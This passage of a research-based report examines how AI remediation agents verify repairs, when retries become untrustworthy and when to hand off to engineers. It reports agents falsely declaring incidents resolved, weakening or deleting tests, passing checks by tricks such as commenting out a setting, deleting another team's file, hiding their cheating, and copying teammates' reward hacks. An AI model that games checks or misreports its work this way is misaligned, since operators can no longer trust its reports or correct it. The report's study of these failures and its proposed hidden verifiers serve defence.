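Waiting alone would not have fixed most of the 340. In some, a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way when the agent declared success. More often, the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records that kept the measurements outside their limits, and most of these services didn't recover during the soak period either. The agents needed to notice the bad measurements and clear up the damage.

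Waiting can also do harm if the agent keeps making changes. Such changes caused many of the other failures in which the agent had fully repaired the system. In 38 trials, for example, the agent fixed the connection pool but then raised its size above the permitted maximum.

An agent can also take longer because its system is already in worse condition. Suppose two agents make the same correct repair to checkout. In the first trial, the errors stop at once and the agent declares success after a minute. In the second, an earlier mistake has left thousands of failed orders in a queue, so the errors continue. The agent spends another 15 minutes looking for the cause, and the trial fails.

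Harder tasks may take longer, so Fu and colleagues compared trials of the same task. In 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes did better than those that took five minutes or more. The average gap over the 12 tasks was 20 percentage points. This comparison doesn't control for differences between models or between individual trials, so the evidence is still correlational. A better experiment would copy the system right after the last correct step and randomly assign each copy to an immediate declaration, a wait without changes, or a wait in which the agent can keep working.

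Until somebody runs that experiment, the most sensible policy is for the agent to keep watching the system during the soak period but stop changing it. Operators could enforce this by withdrawing the agent's permission to make changes. If the measurements are still bad at the end of the period, the agent can start a new attempt or hand off. Even so, 30% of the agents that left the system alone after a full repair still failed.

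### A fault that returned every second

A check can also pass because of when the agent runs it. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second. The agent couldn't reach that process, so no repair could last. They ran one agent configuration 17 times on this version and 17 times on the normal one, and required it to report whether it had resolved the fault.

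On the normal task, the agent repaired the fault and reported this correctly all 17 times. On the modified task, it reported success 11 times. Each false report followed the same sequence:

1. The agent corrects the database.
2. It writes a test record before the fault returns, and the write succeeds.
3. The outside process puts the fault back.
4. The agent reports that it has resolved the incident.

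The successful write was evidence, but it covered less than a second. Ten writes spread over ten seconds would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The benchmark's outcome checks, which covered a longer period, rejected all 11 false reports.

Seventeen trials of one configuration are too few to estimate how often agents make this mistake, and Fu and colleagues offer the test as evidence about their verifier, not about agents. Few real faults return every second, but automation often reverses changes on a slower schedule. For instance, Puppet, which ran every half hour, restarted Reddit's autoscaler. An agent that had stopped the autoscaler and checked a minute later could have made the same mistake.

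### How reliable agents' own checks are

Agents rarely skip checking altogether. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 89 command-line tasks, such as completing a mathematical proof so that it compiles. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the system as it was then, and ran the official tests on it so they could compare the agent's own check with the test results.

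The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the agents detected only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. When a check found no error, the solution was right just 52% of the time.

That last figure is low partly because only about 32 of every 100 first solutions were right. The checks passed about 29 of those, but they also passed about 26 of the 68 wrong ones, so only 29 of the 55 solutions that passed were right. If 80 of the 100 solutions had been right, a pass from the same checks would have been correct 90% of the time. A passing check is therefore weaker evidence on a hard incident, where the agent's repair is less likely to be right.

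The stronger models didn't detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions, compared with 70% for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors, and those it made were probably harder to spot. But it repaired 75% of the errors it found, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Checking and revising still helped a lot, raising average accuracy from 32% for first solutions to 57% for final ones. These figures are approximate because Luo and colleagues used language models to label the transcripts, and on a small sample those labels matched human-corrected ones only 77% to 87% of the time. The tasks also weren't live incidents, where a solution that passes at first can fail later.

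Agents can probably learn to check their work better. Luo and colleagues trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model took over the smaller model's solution, checked it and repaired it if necessary. Success on the command-line tasks rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, although part of the gain came from better first solutions.

Running more checks may not help. In Incident-Arena, agents that ran fewer than five read-only checks after a full repair passed 63% of the time, compared with 66% for five to eight checks and 52% for nine or more. This comparison is also only correlational, since the agents that ran the most checks may have had the most trouble. It is more useful to ask whether a given check would fail if the fault were still there than to ask how many checks to run.

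### What a check should include

The failures in these studies suggest that a check needs to run long enough, use real traffic, include a restart, look for leftover damage and review what the agent changed.

The soak period has to be long enough for the fault to appear. If something reverses changes every half hour, the agent has to watch for more than half an hour. If a fault affects requests at random, the time needed depends on traffic. When a share *p* of requests fail, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the agent needs to watch about 3/*p* requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a fault that breaks one request in 1,000, that means 3,000 requests, which takes 30 seconds at 100 requests a second but 50 minutes at one a second.

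A soak period of 180 seconds wouldn't catch the leaking checkout service, which takes an hour to fail. Repeating the trigger is faster than waiting. If the agent sends 60 test payments with declined cards to a spare copy of checkout, it can empty the connection pool in a few minutes and expose the leak without affecting customers.

Before the agent judges that an incident is over, the repaired system also has to handle traffic like the load that caused the failure. If checkout collapses under the evening peak and the agent repairs it at 3 a.m., an hour without errors is weak evidence that it will hold up the next evening. The agent can replay the peak on a spare copy of the system or keep the incident open until the next real peak has passed. Keeping it open does little harm as long as customers can pay.

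A restart shows whether the repair will persist. An agent may change a setting in a running program but not in the file the program reads at startup, so the next restart brings back the old value. Gao and colleagues describe this problem in a network repair. On a live service, the agent can restart one copy at a time, or at least compare the running settings with the saved ones. It should take its other measurements first, because a restart would hide a leak like the one in checkout.

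Ending a fault doesn't repair the damage it has already done. Duplicate or inconsistent records remained in 507 of the Incident-Arena failures. After a checkout incident, the agent should compare payments with orders to find customers who paid for something the shop never recorded, because an error rate of zero doesn't show whether there are any.

Comparing settings before and after the attempt shows what else the agent changed. Fu and colleagues have details of 439 failures in which the agent made a change that the task didn't permit. In 261 of them, the change was in a different part of the system from the fault. Service measurements may not reveal such a change for weeks, but the comparison shows it immediately.

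### No credit for a correct handoff

An agent in Incident-Arena gets full credit if its repair passes both gates and none otherwise. If it realizes it can't fix a fault and hands off with an accurate account of what it has tried, it scores the same as an agent that falsely declares success. So even an agent with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score if it declares success than if it hands off. If developers choose or train agents by this score, they will favor agents that never hand off.

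In the test with the recurring fault, the agent correctly reported six times that the fault was unresolved. In production, such a report could lead an engineer to find and stop the outside process. But the released benchmark doesn't include that version of the task.

Giving credit for every handoff wouldn't work either. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can appear more accurate if it attempts only easy incidents or passes unresolved work to operators. They recommend measuring both how well a system restores service and how well it stops and lets people take over.

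A fairer benchmark would include some faults that the agent can't repair with its permissions, and give credit for handing those off with an accurate report. An unnecessary handoff would score less than a repair, and a false claim of success would score less than either. The benchmark could also include false alarms, where the right response is to change nothing. According to Fu and colleagues, ORCA-bench has 195 such cases, but it tests only diagnosis from recorded data, so its agents never have to decide whether to leave a live system alone.

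## What happens when an agent retries until a check passes

When an agent retries until its check passes, its later attempts are mostly on hard incidents, where a pass is weaker evidence of a real repair. A pass on a later attempt therefore deserves less trust than a pass on the first attempt, even if the check never changes.

### A model of false passes

Suppose an agent can fix 70% of incidents, and each attempt at one of those has a 40% chance of being a real repair. Nothing the agent can do will fix the other 30%. The check always passes a real repair and passes a wrong one 5% of the time. After each failed check, the agent undoes its changes and tries again.

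Out of 1,000 incidents, the first attempt really repairs 40% of the 700 within reach, which is 280. The other 720 attempts are wrong, and the check passes 36 of them. So 36 of the 316 passes are false, or 11%. The remaining 684 incidents go on to a second attempt, but now only 58% of them are within reach. The same calculation gives the later rows:

| Attempt | Incidents still open | Share within reach | Real repairs | False passes | Chance that a pass is false |
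|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 70% | 280 | 36 | 11% |
| 4 | 387 | 34% | 52 | 17 | 24% |
| 7 | 245 | 10% | 10 | 12 | 55% |
| 10 | 194 | 2% | 2 | 10 | 84% |

The check passes 5% of wrong repairs in every row, but by the tenth attempt the agent has closed nearly all the incidents it could repair, so almost every repair it submits is wrong. STRATUS allowed up to nine retries, so it could have reached the tenth attempt, shown in the last row.

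More generally, let *a* be the share of incidents within reach, *r* the chance that an attempt on one of them works, and *f* the chance that a wrong repair passes. The odds that a pass on attempt *k* is false are

f × [ (1 − r)/r + (1 − a) / (a × r × (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹) ].

The first term in the brackets covers wrong repairs to incidents within reach, and it stays constant. The second covers incidents out of reach, and it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r) with each attempt, or 1.67 in this example.

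Because of that growth, a better check helps less than one might expect. If it passed only 1% of wrong repairs, the chance of a false pass on attempt 7 would fall from 55% to 20%, but it would reach 52% by attempt 10. A check that is five times better therefore allows about three more attempts before the risk returns to roughly the same level.

More retries would make the agent's record look better while adding false closures. With one attempt per incident, the agent closes 32% of incidents. With ten, it closes 82% (818 of 1,000), but 169 of those closures are false. Attempts 7 to 10 add 20 real repairs and 42 false closures. With no limit, every incident would eventually close, and about 35% of the closures would be false.

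The model leaves out learning from failed attempts, which is a large part of the case for retrying. Suppose the first failure teaches the agent enough to raise its chance of success from 40% to 60% on incidents it can repair. The chance that a pass on the second attempt is false then drops from 14% to 8.5%. But the agent also fixes the repairable incidents sooner, so fewer of them remain for later attempts. By the fourth attempt, the chance that a pass is false is 29%, slightly higher than without learning. An agent that learns quickly therefore has less reason to make many attempts.

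### The resampling experiments

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. The share of bugs with at least one successful fix rose from 15.9% to 56%, while the best system making a single attempt fixed 43%. This seemed to be a good case for making hundreds of attempts, but the same tests that would pick out a good fix also decided the score, so a wrong fix that passed them counted as a success.

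*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used short Python exercises with two sets of tests. The few ordinary tests that came with the exercises served as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set determined whether a solution was right. In one exercise, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off their decimals, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

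For one of the two sets of exercises, each model wrote at least 200 solutions per exercise. Stroebl and colleagues found that the false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each solution was independent of the ones before it. The rate rose because most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, which left the hard ones for later attempts.

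Their estimates for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, show how quickly this can happen. Easy exercises made up 58% of the set. The model solved them 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the ordinary tests passed a quarter of its wrong solutions. At these rates, the chance that a passing solution is wrong rises from 16% on the first attempt to 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best limit on attempts. A right solution earned one point, a false pass lost up to eight, and giving up scored zero. When a false pass lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was large enough, the best limit was zero, even though the attempts themselves lost no points.

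The rise was sharp for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, for which the best retry limit was much higher when false passes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. These models are now very old and were tested on programming exercises rather than live incidents, so the specific limits are mostly of historical interest. But the mechanism requires only that some tasks are much harder than others and that the check sometimes passes a wrong answer.

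Later work supports both conditions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B solved the average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. Llama's actual success rates on each problem imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. That is about a third, close to the 30% of incidents out of reach in the model above.

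*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) finds a similar limit when a system generates many answers and submits the most common one. More attempts make it more likely that a right answer is among them, but don't make that answer the most common. The paper finds no such limit when a verifier can reliably pick out the right answer. It is therefore reasonable to retry hundreds of times against a mathematical proof checker, but not against an error-rate alert, which can't reliably identify a correct fix.

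### Why better agents may need fewer attempts

Iyengar also found that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On one set of exercises, 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. These percentages are shares of wrong solutions, so they are compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false passes as a share of passing solutions.

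Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Out of 1,000 solutions, the weak model gets 100 right and has about 14 false passes, so 12% of its passes are false. The strong model gets 900 right and has 31 false passes, so 3% of its passes are false. The strong model's passes are more trustworthy, but the check catches a smaller share of its mistakes.

Suppose a new version of the agent can repair 90% of incidents, with a 70% chance of success on each attempt, but 15% of its wrong repairs pass the check. On the first attempt, 8% of its passes are false, compared with 11% for the old version. By the fourth attempt, 49% are false, compared with 24% for the old version, because an incident that a good agent has failed to repair three times is probably one it can't repair.

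A team that upgrades its agent should re-evaluate the check and consider lowering the limit on attempts, even though raising it will be tempting. For scored checks, such as a model that rates each solution, Iyengar found that adjusting the passing score for each model removed the difference between stronger and weaker models. Checks that only pass or fail can't be adjusted this way.

### Rerunning a check is different from retrying a repair

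After a failed check, an agent can also rerun the check without changing the repair. This is often sensible because checks can fail by chance. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same fix. These tests sometimes rejected even the official fix. They also passed some of the models' fixes only by chance, for example when a program produced a list in the expected order.

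Stopping at the first pass is dangerous because a faulty service can still pass some checks. If a fault makes half of all checks fail, the chance that at least one of five checks passes is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Before running the checks, it helps to decide how many must pass. The last column below assumes that each check on a healthy service has a 5% chance of failing.

| Rule for five checks | The faulty service passes | The healthy service passes |
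|---|---|---|
| Any one passes | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| At least three pass | 50% | 99.9% |
| All five pass | 3% | 77% |

Requiring all five checks to pass is a good rule if the checks are reliable, but with noisy checks it rejects many good repairs, and the agent may undo something that worked. Spreading the checks out also matters, because the fault may be briefly absent when all five run in the same second.

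A testing tool's automatic reruns can also add to the agent's own retries without anyone intending it. Suppose the tool runs each check up to three times and accepts the first pass. If the results are independent, the chance that a wrong repair passes rises from 5% to 14%. In the model of 1,000 incidents, the share of passes that are false rises from 11% to 27% even before the agent retries.

A majority vote looks like a compromise, but it works well only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar gives an example with the following assumptions:

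- 40% of the candidate answers are right. Of these, 90% pass every check and 10% fail every check.
- 60% are wrong. Of these, three in five are plausible enough to pass any one check 75% of the time. The rest pass 5% of the time.

With a single check, 360 of 400 right answers and 282 of 600 wrong ones pass, so 56.1% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose each answer must pass a majority of a very large number of checks. The 360 plausible wrong answers pass 75% of their checks, so practically all of them are accepted, while practically all the other wrong answers are rejected. The number of right answers accepted is still 360, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 50.0%.

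Voting can also help. If each right answer passed 60% of its checks, the vote would accept nearly all of them, and the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 46.0% to 52.6%. Results with real checks were mixed too. Iyengar compared one call to an AI judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On mathematics problems, the extra calls changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, because a third of the wrong answers could pass at least six of the eight available judges. On difficult science questions, the extra calls raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

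A remediation agent's repeated checks are likely to make the same mistakes because they usually use the same measurement. Nine readings of the error rate would all miss the connection leak in the checkout service.

### How agents fit their repairs to the check

In the model, wrong repairs pass by accident. A language-model agent also reads why each attempt failed and adjusts the next one. This usually brings it closer to a real repair, but it can also lead it towards a wrong repair that passes the check.

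Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, describes agents that write tests for a large business web application. When a test fails, an agent revises it and runs it again. Lee analyzed 300 reports from 126 days of operation, covering ten groups of tests. Seven groups eventually passed, but in two of them the agent had weakened the tests:

- In one group, a test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth repair, the agent changed it to accept almost any value that wasn't empty or zero.
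- In another, one of two tests kept failing. On the seventh retry, the agent deleted it and then reported that 100% of the tests had passed.

The apparent success rate was therefore 70%, but it falls to 50% if only honest passes count. All four groups that passed within four retries did so honestly, compared with only one of the three that took longer. Ten groups are far too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with late passes being less trustworthy.

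Lee recommends a limit of six or seven retries because every group that passed did so within that limit. This seems slightly too generous, since the only group that needed a seventh retry passed by deleting a test. Lee makes a stronger recommendation that a person review any change that weakens or removes a test.

An agent can also pass a check without modifying it or doing the work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks by telling agents to pass the checks without doing the work. The agents succeeded on 409 of the tasks (22%), and some of their tricks would be dangerous in operations. One task required a service to wait for its disk before starting. The agent wrote the setting as a comment, which satisfied the check's text search but had no effect on the service. Another task required a script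 to copy a disk image. The agent instead gave the original file a second name, so corrupting the original would have corrupted the "copy" too.

Those agents were told to cheat, so the audit measures how weak the checks were, not how often an agent would cheat in normal use. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, comes closer to measuring that by reporting how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

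Faisal also describes an agent that had to free space in a cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which closely resembles a bad repair. A check on free disk space would have passed.

These rates are per run, so retrying gives an agent more chances to cheat. If the chance were the same on every attempt, an agent that cheats in 8.0% of runs would have a 57% chance of cheating at least once in ten attempts. For an agent with a rate of 0.8%, the chance would be 8%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but accidental false passes remain even with the model that cheats least. In the example with 1,000 incidents, accidental false passes alone make most passes false by the seventh attempt.

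### A separate check that the agent can't read

The most direct defence is a second check that the agent can't read or change. Zeng and colleagues first moved each verifier to a separate environment, which received only the files the agent was supposed to produce. Then they ran up to 15 rounds in which one AI agent looked for ways to cheat and another repaired the verifier. Before accepting a repair, they confirmed that honest solutions still passed.

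They tested the result by telling a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on 102 tasks:

| Share of attempts | Original verifier | Moved to a separate environment | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheating without the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful cheating with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

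Separation more than halved successful cheating when the agent couldn't read the verifier's code, but made almost no difference when it could. Even after all the repairs, an agent with the code cheated successfully more than half the time. The second check therefore has to be hidden from the agent as well as separate.

A hidden check won't stay hidden if the agent can retry against it indefinitely, since every rejection reveals something about what it measures. A better policy is to let the agent retry against the ordinary check, run the hidden check only after a pass, and hand off to a person if the hidden check fails. If the hidden check also passed 5% of wrong repairs and its errors were independent of the ordinary check's, the chance that a pass on attempt 7 was false would fall from 55% to 6%.

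It is hard to make the two checks independent, because they may rely on the same measurements. The agent also needs most of a service's measurements to diagnose the fault, so a team can't hide all of them. But the team can hide which test payments the final check makes and which records it compares.

### A log that the agent doesn't write

If the log shows only "resolved", an incident closed on the first attempt looks the same as one closed on the seventh. The log should include every attempt, every check result and any change to a check. The tools that carry out the repairs should write it, because agents' own accounts aren't reliable enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

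The problem is less common in normal use, but it still occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them anyway.

A log helps only if someone reviews it, and the review can miss things. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to analyze transcripts for cheating. People confirmed every case NIST reported, but the agency warns that its analysis may have missed others.

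Showing the next attempt everything in the log is also risky. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of which could read their teammates' earlier work. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

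Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work). Vaid studied agents working together, and a single agent retrying its own repair may behave differently. Still, the finding complicates the advice that an agent should remember its failed attempts. A reasonable compromise is for both the agent's record of failed attempts and any saved playbooks to include the failed check and the measurements, but leave out any repair that tried to get around the check.

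### Making the check stricter after each failure

If later passes are less trustworthy, the agent can require more evidence before accepting them. To keep the chance of a false pass at 11% in the model, the check would have to pass no more than 2% of wrong repairs on attempt 4, 0.5% on attempt 7 and 0.1% on attempt 10. For the checkout service, the check on the second attempt might add test payments with declined cards, and the check on the third might also require a restart and a longer soak period.

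Iyengar's work on coding agents provides some support for this, since the best passing score depended on how many attempts the agent could make. With one attempt, a fixed passing score reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient verifier for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. Iyengar varied the total number of attempts rather than tightening the check after each failure, so this is only indirect evidence for the policy proposed here.

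A stricter check takes longer and rejects more real repairs. It is also difficult to know how strict a check is. To be 95% confident that it passes no more than 0.1% of wrong repairs, a team would have to test it on about 3,000 wrong repairs and see it reject them all. Few teams could do that for one service. After about six failures in this example, no check that a team could realistically validate would be good enough, so a person should judge the next repair.

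### Counting how often faults return

Limits on attempts don't work if every recurrence counts as a new incident, as with the hourly checkout restarts. A team has to count repairs by service and symptom over days or weeks. When the fault returns, the system should mark the earlier repair as a probable false pass and count the earlier attempts toward the new incident's limit.

Operators can also use these counts to set the retry limit. If faults return after 5% of first-attempt passes but 30% of fourth-attempt passes, the agent should probably stop after three attempts. Estimates for later attempts will be rough because few incidents reach them. In the model, only about 21 of 1,000 incidents pass on attempt 7. A returning symptom can also have a new cause, so some repairs counted as failures may have worked.

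The bigger weakness is that some false passes never trigger another alert. If an agent deletes a test or silences an alarm, the symptom may never return even though the fault remains. For example, customers who paid twice may complain only to their bank, not to the shop. To find such cases, engineers need to inspect a random sample of closed incidents, sampling more heavily from those that took several attempts.

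## Policies that weigh another attempt against a handoff

A retry limit depends on how far a team can trust its checks and on what happens if it hands off or wrongly accepts a fix. A team has more reason to retry if a handoff would wake an engineer at 3 a.m., but less if accepting a failed fix would leave customers locked out for hours.

### A cost rule for the next attempt

Suppose an attempt adds 5 minutes of combined downtime and engineers' time, a handoff adds 60 and a false pass adds 240. A false pass adds the most because the fault continues until somebody notices it. As in the earlier model, the agent can repair 70% of incidents, each attempt at a repairable incident works 40% of the time, and the check passes 5% of wrong repairs.

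Handing off now costs 60 minutes. The alternative is to make one more attempt and hand off if the check fails. If R is the chance of a true repair and F the chance of a false pass, this costs on average

5 + 240F + 60(1 − R − F) = 65 − 60R + 180F.

Another attempt is therefore cheaper than a handoff only if

60R − 180F > 5.

A true repair saves the 60-minute handoff, while a false pass takes 180 minutes longer than the handoff would have. The table gives the left-hand side of the rule, in minutes, for two checks.

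| Attempt | Chance that the incident is beyond the agent | Value if 5% of wrong repairs pass | Value if 1% of wrong repairs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 42% | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 54% | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 77% | −2.6 | 3.9 |

With the 5% check, the agent should make two attempts, because the third is worth only 3.6 minutes and takes 5 minutes. With the 1% check, it should make four. Even with a perfect check, it should make only five, because the sixth has a 6% chance of repairing anything.

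The attempts lose value mainly because each failure is evidence that the agent can't repair the incident. Of 1,000 incidents, 300 are beyond it from the start. Three failed attempts leave about 151 of the other 700 unrepaired, so the chance that an open incident is beyond the agent rises from 30% to 66%. (False passes remove the same share of both groups, so they don't affect this figure.)

Over all 1,000 incidents, two attempts followed by a handoff took an average of 53 minutes per incident, compared with 60 for an immediate handoff. Ten attempts took 72, so an agent that keeps trying does worse than one that hands off immediately.

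The limit depends on the assumptions. If the agent learns enough from the first failure to raise its chance of repairing a repairable incident from 40% to 60%, the rule allows three attempts instead of two. If the penalty for a false pass is 600 minutes, perhaps because the shop loses payment records until the next morning, the agent should hand off without attempting a repair.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule for an agent whose errors nobody catches. It should act only if its chance of being right is at least

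1 − (cost of a handoff / cost of an error).

With the figures above, an attempt needs a 75% chance of success (1 − 60/240) to be justified, and no attempt in the example comes close. A check that catches 95% of wrong repairs lowers the required chance to about 20%, so in this example letting the agent act is justified only with such a check.

### A policy that can also wait or do nothing

Shani and Meek (2009), in *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies*, suggested using records of a hand-written controller's work in a data center to build a controller that caused less downtime. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, also learn a policy from past incidents, but theirs can hand off, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing, as well as carry out one of 12 repairs.

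The policy tries to resolve as many incidents as possible while keeping false remediation below a target that the operator sets. False remediation means a repair that fails or makes things worse, so it includes failures that a check would catch. Before choosing a repair, the policy estimates three risks:

- Blast radius is the share of services that the repair is likely to disturb within a minute, based on which services depend on which.
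- Irreversibility is the chance that an undo would fail or take too long, based on past undos.
- Uncertainty is how much five separately trained models disagree about the outcome. They tend to disagree most about situations unlike any in their training data.

Each risk has its own limit, and the policy rejects a repair that exceeds any of them. A single score could hide differences between repairs. In one of the paper's examples, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70, compared with 0.10 for clearing the cache. An undo would work 25% of the time after the restart and 98% of the time after clearing the cache.

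The policy picks the remaining repair with the highest expected value, which depends partly on what happened in the eight most similar past incidents. It then compares that value with the estimated benefit of a handoff.

In one test, a network fault cut off part of a payment service. A runbook, a fixed list of repairs for each type of fault, would have restarted the service, which could corrupt payments in progress and disrupt six other services. The policy rejected the restart because the restart's irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. A limit of 0.60 would have let the restart pass this check.

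### What the results against a runbook mean

Dai and colleagues injected 11 kinds of fault into Train Ticket, a practice application with 41 services. They compared the full policy with a runbook and with a version of the policy that used a fixed threshold for handing off:

| | Runbook | Fixed threshold | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved | 76.1% | 77.9% | 78.6% |
| False remediation | 18.3% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
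| Handed off | 0% | 43.8% | 36.5% |

The policy resolved slightly more incidents than the runbook with far fewer bad repairs, but "resolved" includes incidents that people repaired after a handoff. If people repaired all of the 36.5% that were handed off, the policy itself resolved only 42.1% of incidents, compared with the 76.1% that the runbook resolved without human help.

The policy may also have reduced false remediation mostly by acting less often. The paper formally defines the false remediation rate as bad repairs divided by all decisions, including handoffs. The policy acted in at most 63.5% of cases, so at least 17.6% of its repairs were bad, compared with 18.3% for the runbook.

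There is better evidence that the policy chooses its handoffs well. When Dai and colleagues adjusted both versions to hand off about 34% of incidents, the full policy had a false remediation rate of 11.4%, compared with 14.1% for the fixed threshold.

The 11.2% rate in the main test exceeded the 10% target. With a 5% target, the rate was 7.8%, and only a loose target of 20% was met, with a rate of 16.2%. To stay under 10%, an operator would have had to set the target at about 8%. The paper calls the target a hard requirement but concedes that meeting it can't be guaranteed, because that would require past incidents to cover every situation the agent might encounter.

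The data are also simulated. The faults ran on real software, but the policy was trained on the past decisions of a simulated operator, a program that chose a quarter of its actions at random. A repair counted as successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds, so restarting the leaking checkout service would have counted too.

The policy also leaves out how many attempts have already failed. Its inputs are the diagnosis, the affected services, the measurements and the on-call load. In the cost example, taking the failed attempts into account more than doubles the estimated chance that the agent can't fix the incident, so a similar policy for deciding on retries in live systems should include their number.

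### Whether an agent should act more when engineers are busy

The policy hands off less often when the on-call team is busy. It handed off 27.8% of incidents at an on-call load of 0.5, but only 2.8% at a load of 0.8.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that sending people more approval requests can make a system less safe, because each request uses attention that a more dangerous one may need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Suppose agents propose 40 repairs during a shift and two are dangerous. An engineer who sees only the ten riskiest can spend several minutes on each, but one who sees all 40 may well approve the two dangerous ones.

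But engineers are often busy because something large has gone wrong. In the October 2025 AWS outage, health checks failed on healthy machines and hundreds of alarms went off. An agent that acts more freely during such an outage relies on its evidence when it is least reliable. The tests on Train Ticket couldn't reveal this problem because each fault affected only one service.

The cost rule can represent both arguments. If a busy period doubles the time lost to a handoff, to 120 minutes, the rule allows five attempts instead of two. A busy team is also slower to notice a false pass, and if the time lost to a false pass also doubles, to 480 minutes, the rule allows only three attempts.

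The policy also learned this behavior from comparisons of successful and failed repairs, not from evidence about busy engineers. The simulated operator handed off uncertain incidents more often when load was high, so the repairs it made under high load were probably the easier ones. This could make acting under load look safer than it is.

A busy team is a good reason to let minor incidents wait, combine related ones into a single page and call in another engineer, but not to accept riskier repairs. The three risk limits offer some protection against this, but they can vary with the state of the system, which includes the on-call load.

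Improving the evidence is a safer way to reduce handoffs. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which finds the faulty part behind network incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An older system added up scores from different measurements and always blamed something, even when the network wasn't at fault. It was wrong 18% to 22% of the time.

CoreSec gives each data source a fixed role. For some faults, it needs a fresh reading from one particular sensor to reach a verdict, unless another source provides decisive evidence. It reruns the diagnosis for 16 minutes as data arrives. If the evidence is still missing or contradictory, CoreSec abstains, blocks automatic repairs and sends the on-call engineer a list of what was missing. Engineers told the developers that they preferred this at 3 a.m. to a confident wrong answer, which could take 20 minutes to disprove.

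Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, CoreSec's share of wrong answers fell below 1%, and Gaikwad and Pandey report that abstaining cut wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%. CoreSec abstained on 10% of incidents at first and now abstains on 1.5%, almost entirely because the team added data sources to fill the gaps. The engineers who decided the true cause of each incident could see CoreSec's answer, which makes its error rate less certain. The older system's error rate doesn't have this problem, but the improvement is probably too large to be explained by that difference.

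### Whether agents can apply such rules themselves

To apply the cost rule itself, an agent would have to estimate its chance of success, compare that estimate with the costs, and act on the result. Studies from 2026 find weaknesses at all three steps.

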